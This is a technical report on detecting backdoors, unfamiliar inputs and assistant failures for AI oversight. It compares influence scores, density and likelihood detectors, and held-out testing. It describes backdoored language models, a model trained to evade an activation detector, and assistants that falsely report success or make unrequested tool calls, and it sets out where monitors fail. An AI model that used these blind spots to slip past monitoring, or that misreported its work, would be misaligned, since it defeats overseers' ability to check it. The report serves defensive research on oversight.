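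Averaging over the whole reference set can hide a close match when the set covers many tasks. Suppose a new calendar request has a correlation of 0.9 with ten checked calendar cases and 0.05 with 290 cases of other kinds. The average is about 0.08, so the request looks unexplained. For images, Keenan and colleagues therefore also try averaging within each class and taking the highest result, which here would be 0.9. Taking the highest correlation with any single case would also work, but then one mistaken approval could make a bad response look explained.

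### How curvature separates two similar gradients

When the sampled parameters stay close to the trained ones, the covariance of two losses is approximately

∇*ℓ*(*z*)ᵀ (*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*′)

This formula drops the minus sign from the classical one and adds a constant *γ*, called damping, to every curvature. *H* now measures curvature on the trusted cases.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. With *β* = 1 and a damping of 1, the formula gives the first direction a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, and the second a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A trusted case has the gradient (1, 0):

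| New gradient | Plain cosine | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.30 |

For (1, 1), the weighted inner product with the trusted gradient is 0.09. The weighted squared lengths are 0.09 for the trusted gradient and 0.09 + 0.91 = 1 for the new one, so the correlation is 0.09 / √(0.09 × 1) = 0.30. The second parameter hardly affects the trusted cases, so the sampling can move it a long way. This makes the loss on the new input vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the trusted case.

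Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors have to use such flat directions. An attacker who changed the model in a steep direction would damage its ordinary answers, and normal testing would probably reveal the damage. They checked this on an image network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the full Hessian. For ordinary images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients, while for images with the backdoor trigger it took 1,605.

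They also derive a condition for detection, *R*²*A* > 1. *R* compares the trusted gradients' overlap with ordinary gradients to their overlap with backdoored ones, and *A* measures how much larger the backdoored gradients are after weighting. In the small network, *R*²*A* was 1.15, just above the threshold, and they acknowledge that larger models may have different properties.

### Results on backdoored models

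The main image test used 25 combinations of seven backdoor attacks and four image collections. In each case the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The trusted images came from the standard test sets, so they were known to be clean without human review.

Keenan and colleagues scored each defence with an effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

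A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 4% and normal accuracy from 93% to 89% has a rating of (0.96 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5. These are the average ratings:

| Images | Best existing defence | Overall average | Best class | Best class, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Road signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
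| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The best existing defence differs between collections, and none averaged more than 0.833 overall. The influence score's 0.928 is substantially higher, but which version of the score works best also depends on the images. An overseer who does not know what the failures look like would have trouble choosing a version.

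Each detector's rating is the highest it achieved at any threshold, and finding that threshold requires knowing which images carry the trigger, which a real overseer doesn't know. The ratings also fell sharply when the backdoor was rare. With 0.1% of the training images altered, the best influence score had an average rating of 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, both close to the 0.5 for doing nothing.

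Attackers can defeat activation-based detectors by optimising against them, which is one motive for using influence instead. Keenan and colleagues compared the two approaches on language models that give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger is present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The activation-based methods included both plain and normalised Mahalanobis distance. These were the AUROCs:

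| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based method | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, early in training | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, later in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to evade a detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

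The model in the last row was trained against a Mahalanobis detector. Nobody tried to evade the influence score, so the perfect result does not show that the score would withstand a determined attacker.

The hostile reply also makes this test easier than most oversight problems, because every backdoored response contained the same three words, which a simple text filter could find. The influence score depends on the loss for the reply, so part of its advantage may come from the odd wording. A smaller experiment with "quirky" models, whose normal and abnormal answers look the same, suggests that wording does not explain all of the advantage.

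The sample was also small for judging false alarms. Each test had at most 313 ordinary conversations, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about three of them. An AUROC of 0.98 on such a sample is weak evidence that the method could work at the much lower false positive rates a busy service needs.

### Results on unfamiliar images

Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on OOD images, using ordinary held-out photographs as the reference set and the model's training data as the sampling set. They changed the loss to measure how far the model's whole list of class probabilities shifted, because a network often spreads its probability over several classes when an image is unfamiliar. "Near" images resemble the reference collection, and "far" images are plainly different. These were the AUROCs:

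| Reference images | Unfamiliar images | Influence, one input at a time | Influence, whole batch | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.906 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 0.694 |

When the method scored one image at a time, it did worse than nearest-neighbour distance in all four tests. A developer who only wants to find unfamiliar inputs therefore has little reason to compute influence scores.

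The batch version did best on far images and raised the average backdoor rating to 0.972. It correlates all the inputs' losses with one another, uses the results to place the inputs on a map, and measures each input's distance from the ten nearest trusted cases. An overseer who reviews a day's conversations together could use this version, and the map might save work by grouping failures with a common cause. In a language model with two backdoors, each backdoor formed its own group. The batch version helps less with a failure that occurs only once, because there are no similar failures to group it with.

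### How reliable influence estimates are

Many researchers have doubted that influence scores work in deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the scores with the effect of retraining a tiny network that classified flowers. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.508 when it did not. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Large language models are far wider and deeper than any of these networks.

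Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution, while the formula stays near the existing one. Damping keeps the parameters even closer to it. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining includes the effect of training for longer. For most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller.

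The formula does predict well how the existing model would respond if one example's weight changed while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed as close as possible to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses this interpretation for language models. It also suits oversight, because an overseer wants to know what the current model's answer depends on. The overseer does not plan to retrain the model without a particular checked case, so the formula's poor match with retraining is a weaker objection here.

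A high influence score can still reflect the wrong kind of similarity. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of small language models. They trained one model in each pair on all the data and the other without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took questions that only the first model answered correctly and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

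For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the right pattern. For words such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, although a simple keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35% in one text collection and 26% in Wikipedia, but many of the other examples were indirectly relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two places, and 19% mentioned both. The plain gradient inner product was consistently the weakest of the three methods compared, which supports correcting for curvature.

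These results concern training examples, but a checked set could have the same problem. An approved conversation about a "Gym Beats" playlist might appear to explain a new one mainly because both contain the same title. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting each example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. An overseer could similarly compare how well the checked cases explain the assistant's actual reply with how well they explain an opposite reply to the same input, such as an honest report of the error. The influence of shared names and titles would then mostly cancel out.

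The sampling adds another source of error. In image experiments, Kreer and colleagues predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best classical method, but they did worse with a very small language model. They blame the difficulty of sampling language model parameters, for which good settings are not yet known. Keenan and colleagues found stable results across a wide range of settings, but tested only one backdoored image network. A developer should repeat the calculation with different random noise and check that the same inputs receive low scores.

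### Planted faults and honest mistakes

Most of the evidence for this use of influence comes from faults that researchers planted, mainly backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also relies on deliberately modified "quirky" datasets. An attacker has a reason to keep a backdoor separate from the model's normal behaviour, because that helps hide it, but an unintended mistake may use exactly the same parameters as a correct answer.

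An assistant that reports success after every tool call would give the false playlist reply for the same reason it gives its approved replies. The losses on the false and approved replies should then rise and fall together, so the detector would not flag the false one. If the assistant reads the tool's result but has a separate habit of hiding errors, the correlation might be low enough for the detector to flag the false reply.

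Keenan and colleagues say that a trusted set needs cases with trustworthy internal mechanisms as well as acceptable outputs. Reviewers can usually judge only the outputs, but they could gather some evidence about the mechanism by changing the tool's result and checking whether the reply changes too. An approved report of success would then enter the trusted set only if the assistant also reported the failure when the tool returned an error.

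Mistaken approvals make the score less sensitive to the same kind of failure. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger that the detector was meant to find, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the overall average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the best-class version. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so a few mistaken approvals of one kind should do little harm to the search for other kinds of failure.

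The language-model version also averages the loss over every token in the reply, so one false "ready" can have little effect on the score of a long reply. Averaged activations have the same problem. Kreer and colleagues calculate influence separately for each pair of tokens. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they found strong correlations between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle". A developer could use this method to find the part of a reply that the checked cases explain least well, although nobody has shown that this exposes false statements.

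### The cost of each score

Every parameter change requires another pass through the model for each new input. Keenan and colleagues measured the time per case on one H100, a processor for data centres:

| Model | Method | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | Fast existing detector | 0.003 s |
| Image network | Influence, 2,000 changes | 0.12 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based detectors | about 0.1 s |
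| Gemma 2 2B | Influence, 1,000 changes | 12 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Influence, 1,000 changes | 26 s |

Scoring a million conversations a day at 26 seconds each would keep about 300 of these processors busy. In an image test, 250 changes were enough for stable results, which would reduce the computation considerably if the same held for language models. A service that scores inputs as they arrive also has to repeat the sampling or store the altered parameters. Storing 1,000 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 TB at two bytes per parameter.

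The method needs relatively few checked cases. On one image task, 50 reference images gave an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the method also needs a sampling set, which contained 4,096 ordinary conversations in the language-model tests. A developer with only a few hundred human-checked cases could use them as the reference set and draw the sampling set from unreviewed conversations, but would have to assume that few of those conversations contain the failure in question.

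Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then calculating influence only for the inputs it flags. This keeps the amount of compute manageable, but the influence score can then only remove false alarms. It can't catch failures that the first detector missed, including any that an attacker designed to look normal in the activations. To find some of these missed failures, a developer would also have to calculate influence for a random sample of the unflagged inputs.

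## How density-based detectors compare

Density-based detectors, which flag inputs that have low probability under a distribution fitted to reference data, usually need far less computation than influence scores. Suppose the reference data are checked conversations with an average length of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. A Gaussian fitted to these lengths has its lowest density far from the average, so a detector set to flag 5% of similar conversations would flag those shorter than 304 tokens or longer than 696. For whole images or texts, developers replace the Gaussian with a generative model, which learns to produce data like the reference set.

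*WAIC, but Why?* (2018) points out that this approach is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of anomalies in advance. That suits oversight, because nobody knows what the next unforeseen failure will look like.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, so it can serve as the density model for text. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for a text of *n* tokens:

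perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* log *p*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens))

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

In a conversation of 600 tokens that each have a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Changing one token's probability to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity only to 2.02. A detector could instead score each conversation by its least probable token, but it would then flag many harmless conversations because they contain a rare surname or a product code.

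The choice of language model also matters. An assistant's replies usually have low perplexity under the assistant itself, because it tends to pick high-probability tokens. To measure how unusual a conversation is relative to the checked cases, a developer would have to fit a model to those cases, for example by fine-tuning a copy of a language model on them.

### When foreign data look more likely

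Generative models can give higher likelihood to data unlike their training set than to data like it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for each image. The paper measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each number in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

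| Training images | New images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged the least likely images would flag ordinary photographs of dogs and trucks before most images of house numbers.

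Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the problem to how much the images vary. Suppose a reference set has mean 0 and variance 4, and foreign data have mean 0 and variance 0.25. A Gaussian fitted to the reference set has a log density of a constant minus *x*²/8. The average of *x*² is 4 in the reference set and 0.25 in the foreign data, so the foreign data's average log density is higher by 3.75/8, or about 0.47. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the gap is 1,440.

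For other densities, they derive an approximate version of this gap:

gap ≈ ½ Σ*ⱼ* *cⱼ*(*vⱼ* − *uⱼ*)

Here *vⱼ* and *uⱼ* are the variances of the foreign and reference data in dimension *j*, and *cⱼ* is the curvature of the log density, which is negative around a peak. If the foreign data vary less, both factors are negative and the gap is positive. The house-number images have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary 11% to 21% less in each colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that making an image greyer raised its likelihood. They applied the formula, which assumes that the two datasets have equal averages, only to a restricted version of Glow.

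A density model may assign high probability to a short, formulaic reply, as it can to a grey image. For example, "Your playlist is ready" puts common words in a common order, so the model could easily score it as more probable than an accurate account of an unusual tool error.

### How a change of coordinates reverses the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better generative model would not guarantee anomaly detection even if it learned the true density, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

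Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of length *x*, between 0 and 1 metre, and the density of edge lengths is 2*x*. Cube A has an edge of 0.25 metres and cube B an edge of 0.75 metres, so their densities are 0.5 and 1.5. A detector would rank A as more unusual. Now suppose the factory records each cube's volume, *y* = *x*³, instead. The change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the rate at which the new coordinate stretches the old one:

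*p*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) / |d*y*/d*x*| = 2*x* / 3*x*² = 2 / (3*x*)

The densities are now 2.67 for A and 0.89 for B, so the detector would rank B as more unusual. If the factory recorded the area of one face, it could not rank them at all:

| Recorded quantity | Density at A | Density at B | More unusual cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length, *x* | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| Face area, *x*² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
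| Volume, *x*³ | 2.67 | 0.89 | B |

The cubes are the same in every row, and anyone can calculate one quantity from another. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, with unlimited data, a detector's results should not change when someone rewrites the data in an equivalent form. Density-based detectors don't meet this requirement, because Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points. With two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another case where a change of variables defeats density-based detection.

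Le Lan and Dinh accept that people would rarely choose coordinates designed to mislead a detector, but note that cameras and image processing also transform the data, in ways that developers may not fully understand. The layers of a neural network transform it too. Rescaling every input by the same factors is harmless because it divides all the densities by one constant and leaves their order unchanged, but the non-linear steps in a network can change the order.

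The formula does not apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that choices such as how to split text into tokens have a similar effect. Suppose half of an assistant's replies report success, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and a tenth report an error, always in the same words. Each success message has a probability of 0.5% and the error message 10%. The error message is 20 times as likely as any one success message, so a detector based on likelihood would rank it as more normal, although success is five times as common as error. Grouping replies by meaning would reverse the ranking, but someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing.

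### Typicality tests

A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It accepts an input *x* if

|log *p*(*x*) − average log *p* of reference data| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* sets the tolerance. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a test that accepted images between 3 and 4 bits per dimension would flag a house number at 2.389.

The case for such tests comes from the geometry of high dimensions. If a vector contains 1,024 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its length is nearly always close to √1,024 = 32. The point of highest density is the vector of all zeros, which is atypical because its length is 0. *Trust The Typical* reports that 10,000 safe texts followed this pattern closely in a 1,024-dimensional embedding space.

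Typicality also depends on what the developer measures. The list of zeros has a highly unusual length, but its average entry is 0, exactly as expected. Changing the coordinates can also stop the test from flagging anything. If the factory records face areas, every cube has the same density, so they all pass.

Researchers also disagree about why foreign data can score well. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) questions the assumption that the reference distribution has any density where foreign images lie. If it has none there, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and their high scores would be errors in the trained model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. An overseer has only the trained model's estimates, so that model's errors matter whichever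 side is right.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the density of an input under the reference distribution with its density under a background distribution, which represents where anomalies might come from. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the background makes every edge length equally likely, cubes A and B have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 whether the factory records edges, areas or volumes.

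The ratio also fits the question better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on its density under both distributions:

odds that *x* is foreign = prior odds × *p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x* | reference)

The drawback is that the developer has to guess what foreign inputs look like. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how much performance depends on this guess. In the experiment, the background was altered CIFAR-10 images and the foreign inputs were house numbers at different levels of brightness. With blurred images as the background, the AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.995 at a fifth of it, but only 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. With randomly altered images, it was 0.050 at normal brightness, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

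For language models, a developer can compare a general model with a copy fine-tuned on the reference data. Suppose an error message has a probability of 0.01 under the general model and 0.0001 under a copy fine-tuned on checked conversations in which every tool worked. The ratio of 100 shows that the message is ordinary text but rare in the checked set. Perplexity under the general model alone would miss that rarity. But the method requires running two models, and *Trust The Typical* warns that it assumes the general model covers every kind of anomaly. Harmless new inputs can also produce a high ratio.

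### Where distance and density meet

Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs as a Gaussian density does because, for a Gaussian with centre *μ* and covariance Σ over *D* numbers,

−2 log *p*(*z*) = *d*(*z*)² + log |Σ| + *D* log 2π

where *d*(*z*) is the Mahalanobis distance and the last two terms are the same for every input. Nearest-neighbour distance is closely related to density too, because a region where the *k*-th neighbour is far away contains few reference cases. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance, which makes it a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, apart from a constant.

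Whether a detector uses distance or density matters less than which space it works in and which reference set it uses. For example, a Gaussian fitted to pixels and one fitted to a late layer's activations can rank the same images in opposite orders.

A better-fitting density does not guarantee better detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with reference data with mean 0 and foreign data with mean 2, both with variance 1. A Gaussian centred at 0 fits the reference data perfectly, but it scores a reference input at −1.5 as more unusual than a foreign input at 1, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A Gaussian centred far to the left fits the reference data terribly, but it scores inputs as more unusual the further right they are, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

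They found the same conflict in a real network. They started with the Gaussians used for Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. The fit to the reference images got worse, but detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

### Whether these detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues also criticise detectors that use a classifier's features (its activations) or its logits (the raw scores from which it calculates class probabilities), because neither kind shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors show whether the input produces unusual activations, and logit-based detectors show whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane a cat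 with high confidence.

A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their activations lay almost entirely among those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error any feature-based detector would share. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a simple classifier on their activations to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier was trained on examples of both, whereas a real detector would never have the unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage and a very large network, one minus the AUROC was above 5% when the unfamiliar images resembled ImageNet but belonged to other classes. They call this error irreducible, which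 is too strong because the classifier was linear and used only the network's final features. A non-linear classifier or an earlier layer might separate more of the images.

Most detectors did much worse than this limit, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant directions in the activations. Using the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to keep raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others, so an overseer could not choose them in advance.

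The logit-based detectors had a different weakness. When the score was the highest class probability, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images. Familiar images that showed several objects often looked uncertain because more than one label was correct. In a similar test on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted at least 95% of unfamiliar sentence pairs taken from image captions.

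Among the remedies Li and colleagues tried, training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "unfamiliar" class worked only when the new inputs resembled the examples of that class. In one test, a classifier given cups and skyscrapers as examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

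They also object to using epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, because unfamiliar inputs would still exist after enough training data had removed it. The same objection applies to kernel variance, which shrinks as checks accumulate. Even so, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that a measure of epistemic uncertainty did best at OOD detection among the uncertainty measures they compared. Other measures worked better for deciding when a model should decline to answer or which examples people should label, so Hofman and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the task.

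### Why oversight asks a different question

Li and colleagues want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, while an overseer wants to know whether earlier checks support trust in the model's response. That depends partly on whether the model treats the new input like one already checked, so some of the errors they count do little harm to oversight. If BART judges caption pairs as accurately as the text it trained on, the detector can accept them with little harm, and flagging them all would only fill the review queue with new but harmless inputs.

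This reply does not work for the dogs. Their activations correctly indicate that the network treats them like cats, and people may have checked hundreds of cats. But "cat" is the wrong answer for a dog, so feature collapse makes the approvals appear to cover images that the network gets wrong.

A separate embedding model for images could expose some of these cases. If it can distinguish dogs from cats, it would place a dog far from every checked cat, while the classifier's own activations would place the dog close to them. That disagreement is a reason for review, because the classifier may not be detecting an important difference. Comparing the two models would also flag harmless differences, such as those between a drawing and a photograph of the same cat, so a person still has to decide whether the difference should change the answer. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

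### Modelling safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* uses three embedding models in its detector, T3, which learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt that reaches its *k*-th nearest safe neighbour, and a ball around every new prompt that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It then calculates four statistics:

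- whether the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball
- how many safe prompts' balls contain it
- what share of the safe prompts lie inside the new prompt's own ball
- whether that ball contains any safe prompt at all

T3 is a density-based detector built on nearest-neighbour distances. It uses these distances to compute 12 numbers for each prompt, then fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers for safe prompts. The support vector machine draws a boundary around this reference data.

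*Trust The Typical* describes its main error figures as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. One test used 46 attacks and 250 held-out safe prompts, and the reported rate was 4.35%. That is 2 of the 46 attacks, but it does not match any whole number of the 250 safe prompts. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. On that reading, the support vector version had these results:

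| Test | Harmful prompts | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 0.994 | 98.0% |
| HASOC | Hate speech | 0.963 | 81.4% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 0.958 | 82.7% |
| OR-Bench | Toxic requests | 0.934 | 74.8% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreaks | 0.862 | 54.6% |
| BeaverTails | Varied harmful requests | 0.608 | 12.4% |
| XSTest | Requests close to safe ones | 0.580 | 12.4% |

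The best results may be largely due to differences in format. In the tests of offensive posts, the harmful text came from social media, while the safe text came from collections of instructions for AI assistants. A detector that only recognised social media posts would also score well. OR-Bench is a fairer test because it supplies both the harmful and the safe prompts, and the safe ones are prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The hardest test compared preferred and rejected replies from one collection, often with very similar wording. On that test, T3 and every other method did about as well as chance.

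T3 also benefits when a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, because two of its four statistics depend on the other new prompts in the batch. Harmful prompts of one kind have close neighbours there, so their balls are small and contain few safe prompts. Without these two statistics, the share of harmful prompts missed in one comparison rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A rare failure among ordinary conversations would not have this advantage. All these results also assume a 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for a busy service.

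Simpler detectors applied to one embedding model's representations had much the same problem as Glow. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.25 on BeaverTails, so it usually rated a harmful request as more normal than a safe prompt. The harmful requests may vary less than the safe prompts and sit near the centre of the safe prompts, as the house numbers did relative to the CIFAR-10 images. *Trust The Typical* does not test this explanation.

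T3 has practical advantages. It reached an AUROC of around 0.9 with only about 1,000 safe prompts, and its results varied little across more than 14 languages. Checking text every 20 tokens or so during generation slowed a very small language model by 1.5% to 6%. However, the reference set contained prompts that the researchers assumed to be safe, and no verdicts on any model's responses. T3 therefore measures whether text resembles safe text, and an overseer would still have to test whether T3 can find unchecked behaviour.

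### Choosing between the scores

Representation distance is usually the best detector to start with, and kernel variance and influence scores are follow-up checks. Perplexity is a fallback when only token probabilities are available. In the table, a pass means one run of a model over the text.

| Score | Question answered | Access needed | Cost per input | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
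| Representation distance | Are the activations far from those of checked cases? | Activations | One pass and a quick lookup | A failure with activations like those of an approved case | A harmless request in a new language or format |
| Kernel variance | Is the gradient unlike any combination of checked gradients? | Parameters and gradients | About three passes | A new combination of features checked separately | A good response that depends on parameters no check has covered |
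| Influence | Do small parameter changes affect this response and checked ones differently? | Parameters and gradients | Hundreds or thousands of passes | A mistake that uses the same parameters as correct answers | A good response produced in a new way |
| Perplexity | Is the text hard for a language model to predict? | Token probabilities | One pass | A fluent but false reply | Rare names, codes or spellings |
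| Likelihood | Does a model fitted to the reference set give the input low density? | Reference data and a fitted generative model | One pass, after training the generative model | A simple or repetitive foreign input | A complex but acceptable input |

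## Testing a score before relying on it

All of these scores have blind spots, and a developer can find out how much they matter only by testing a score on failures that played no part in building it. Such a test could have six steps:

1. Choose several kinds of failure and remove every example of them from the reference set and from any data used to tune the score.
2. Write down the layer, the other settings and which direction of the score counts as suspicious.
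3. Set the threshold on a separate sample of acceptable cases, so that the score flags a stated share of them, such as 1%.
4. Measure recall on each kind of failure separately.
5. Measure the false positive rate on harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds.
6. Repeat the comparison with failures and acceptable cases of similar length.

### Holding out whole kinds of failure

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the examples and keep some back. This gives misleading results when the examples come from a few distinct sources. If the normal cases are office emails and the attacks come from a collection of jailbreaks, a detector that only recognises emails will pass the test.

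*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with simple classifiers that used a language model's activations to recognise malicious prompts. The prompts came from 18 datasets, 11 of which were entirely malicious or entirely benign. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the malicious-prompt classifier could have scored well partly by recognising datasets.

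*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 29 datasets, in which the best classifier dropped from 0.998 to 0.918. The choice of held-out dataset mattered much more than the design of the classifier, and on one dataset all five designs were less than 3% accurate. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports drops of 15 to 99 percentage points from an accuracy of over 98%. With differences this large, an average over all the held-out sets gives little information about the next unforeseen failure, which is why the fourth step calls for separate results.

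These classifiers learned from labelled attacks, whereas a distance score fitted only to acceptable cases can't learn which sources are malicious. But it can still mistake an unfamiliar source for unfamiliar behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the performance of simpler scores drops less on new sources. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) held out each of seven benchmarks in turn and compared a score based on the average activations of safe and unsafe examples with a set of optimised boundaries. Both had an AUROC of 0.889 on the held-out benchmarks, although the optimised boundaries had done better on familiar ones.

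A developer should also hold out closely related failures together. Feng and colleagues retrained their Gemma 2 9B guard model with added examples of an assistant secretly making tool calls that nobody requested. Recall on a different kind of deception, where the assistant invents a tool or reports success after an error, rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Holding out only the second kind would have made the guard look much better prepared for unforeseen failures than it was. Varied training data did not make recall on unseen failures reliable either. When they trained a guard on six of the seven kinds of failure in MOOD and tested it on the seventh, recall was 81.6% for scheming but only 1.9% for insecure code.

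### Fixing the direction in advance

Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.42 gives one of 0.58, because every pair that was in the wrong order is now in the right one. If developers choose the direction after seeing the results, no score can have an AUROC below 0.5. Three useless scores with AUROCs of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.57 average about 0.50, but choosing each direction afterwards raises the average to 0.55.

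Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They cite an earlier finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC once someone uses labels to choose their direction, so they compared their own probes with ten million random ones.

Choosing the direction from a separate set of labelled examples is legitimate, but the test then measures a score that depends on labelled examples of the anomalies. An overseer does not have these for a failure nobody has foreseen. When Saghir chose the direction this way for a distance score on four tasks, the average AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625.

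### Seven failures kept out of training

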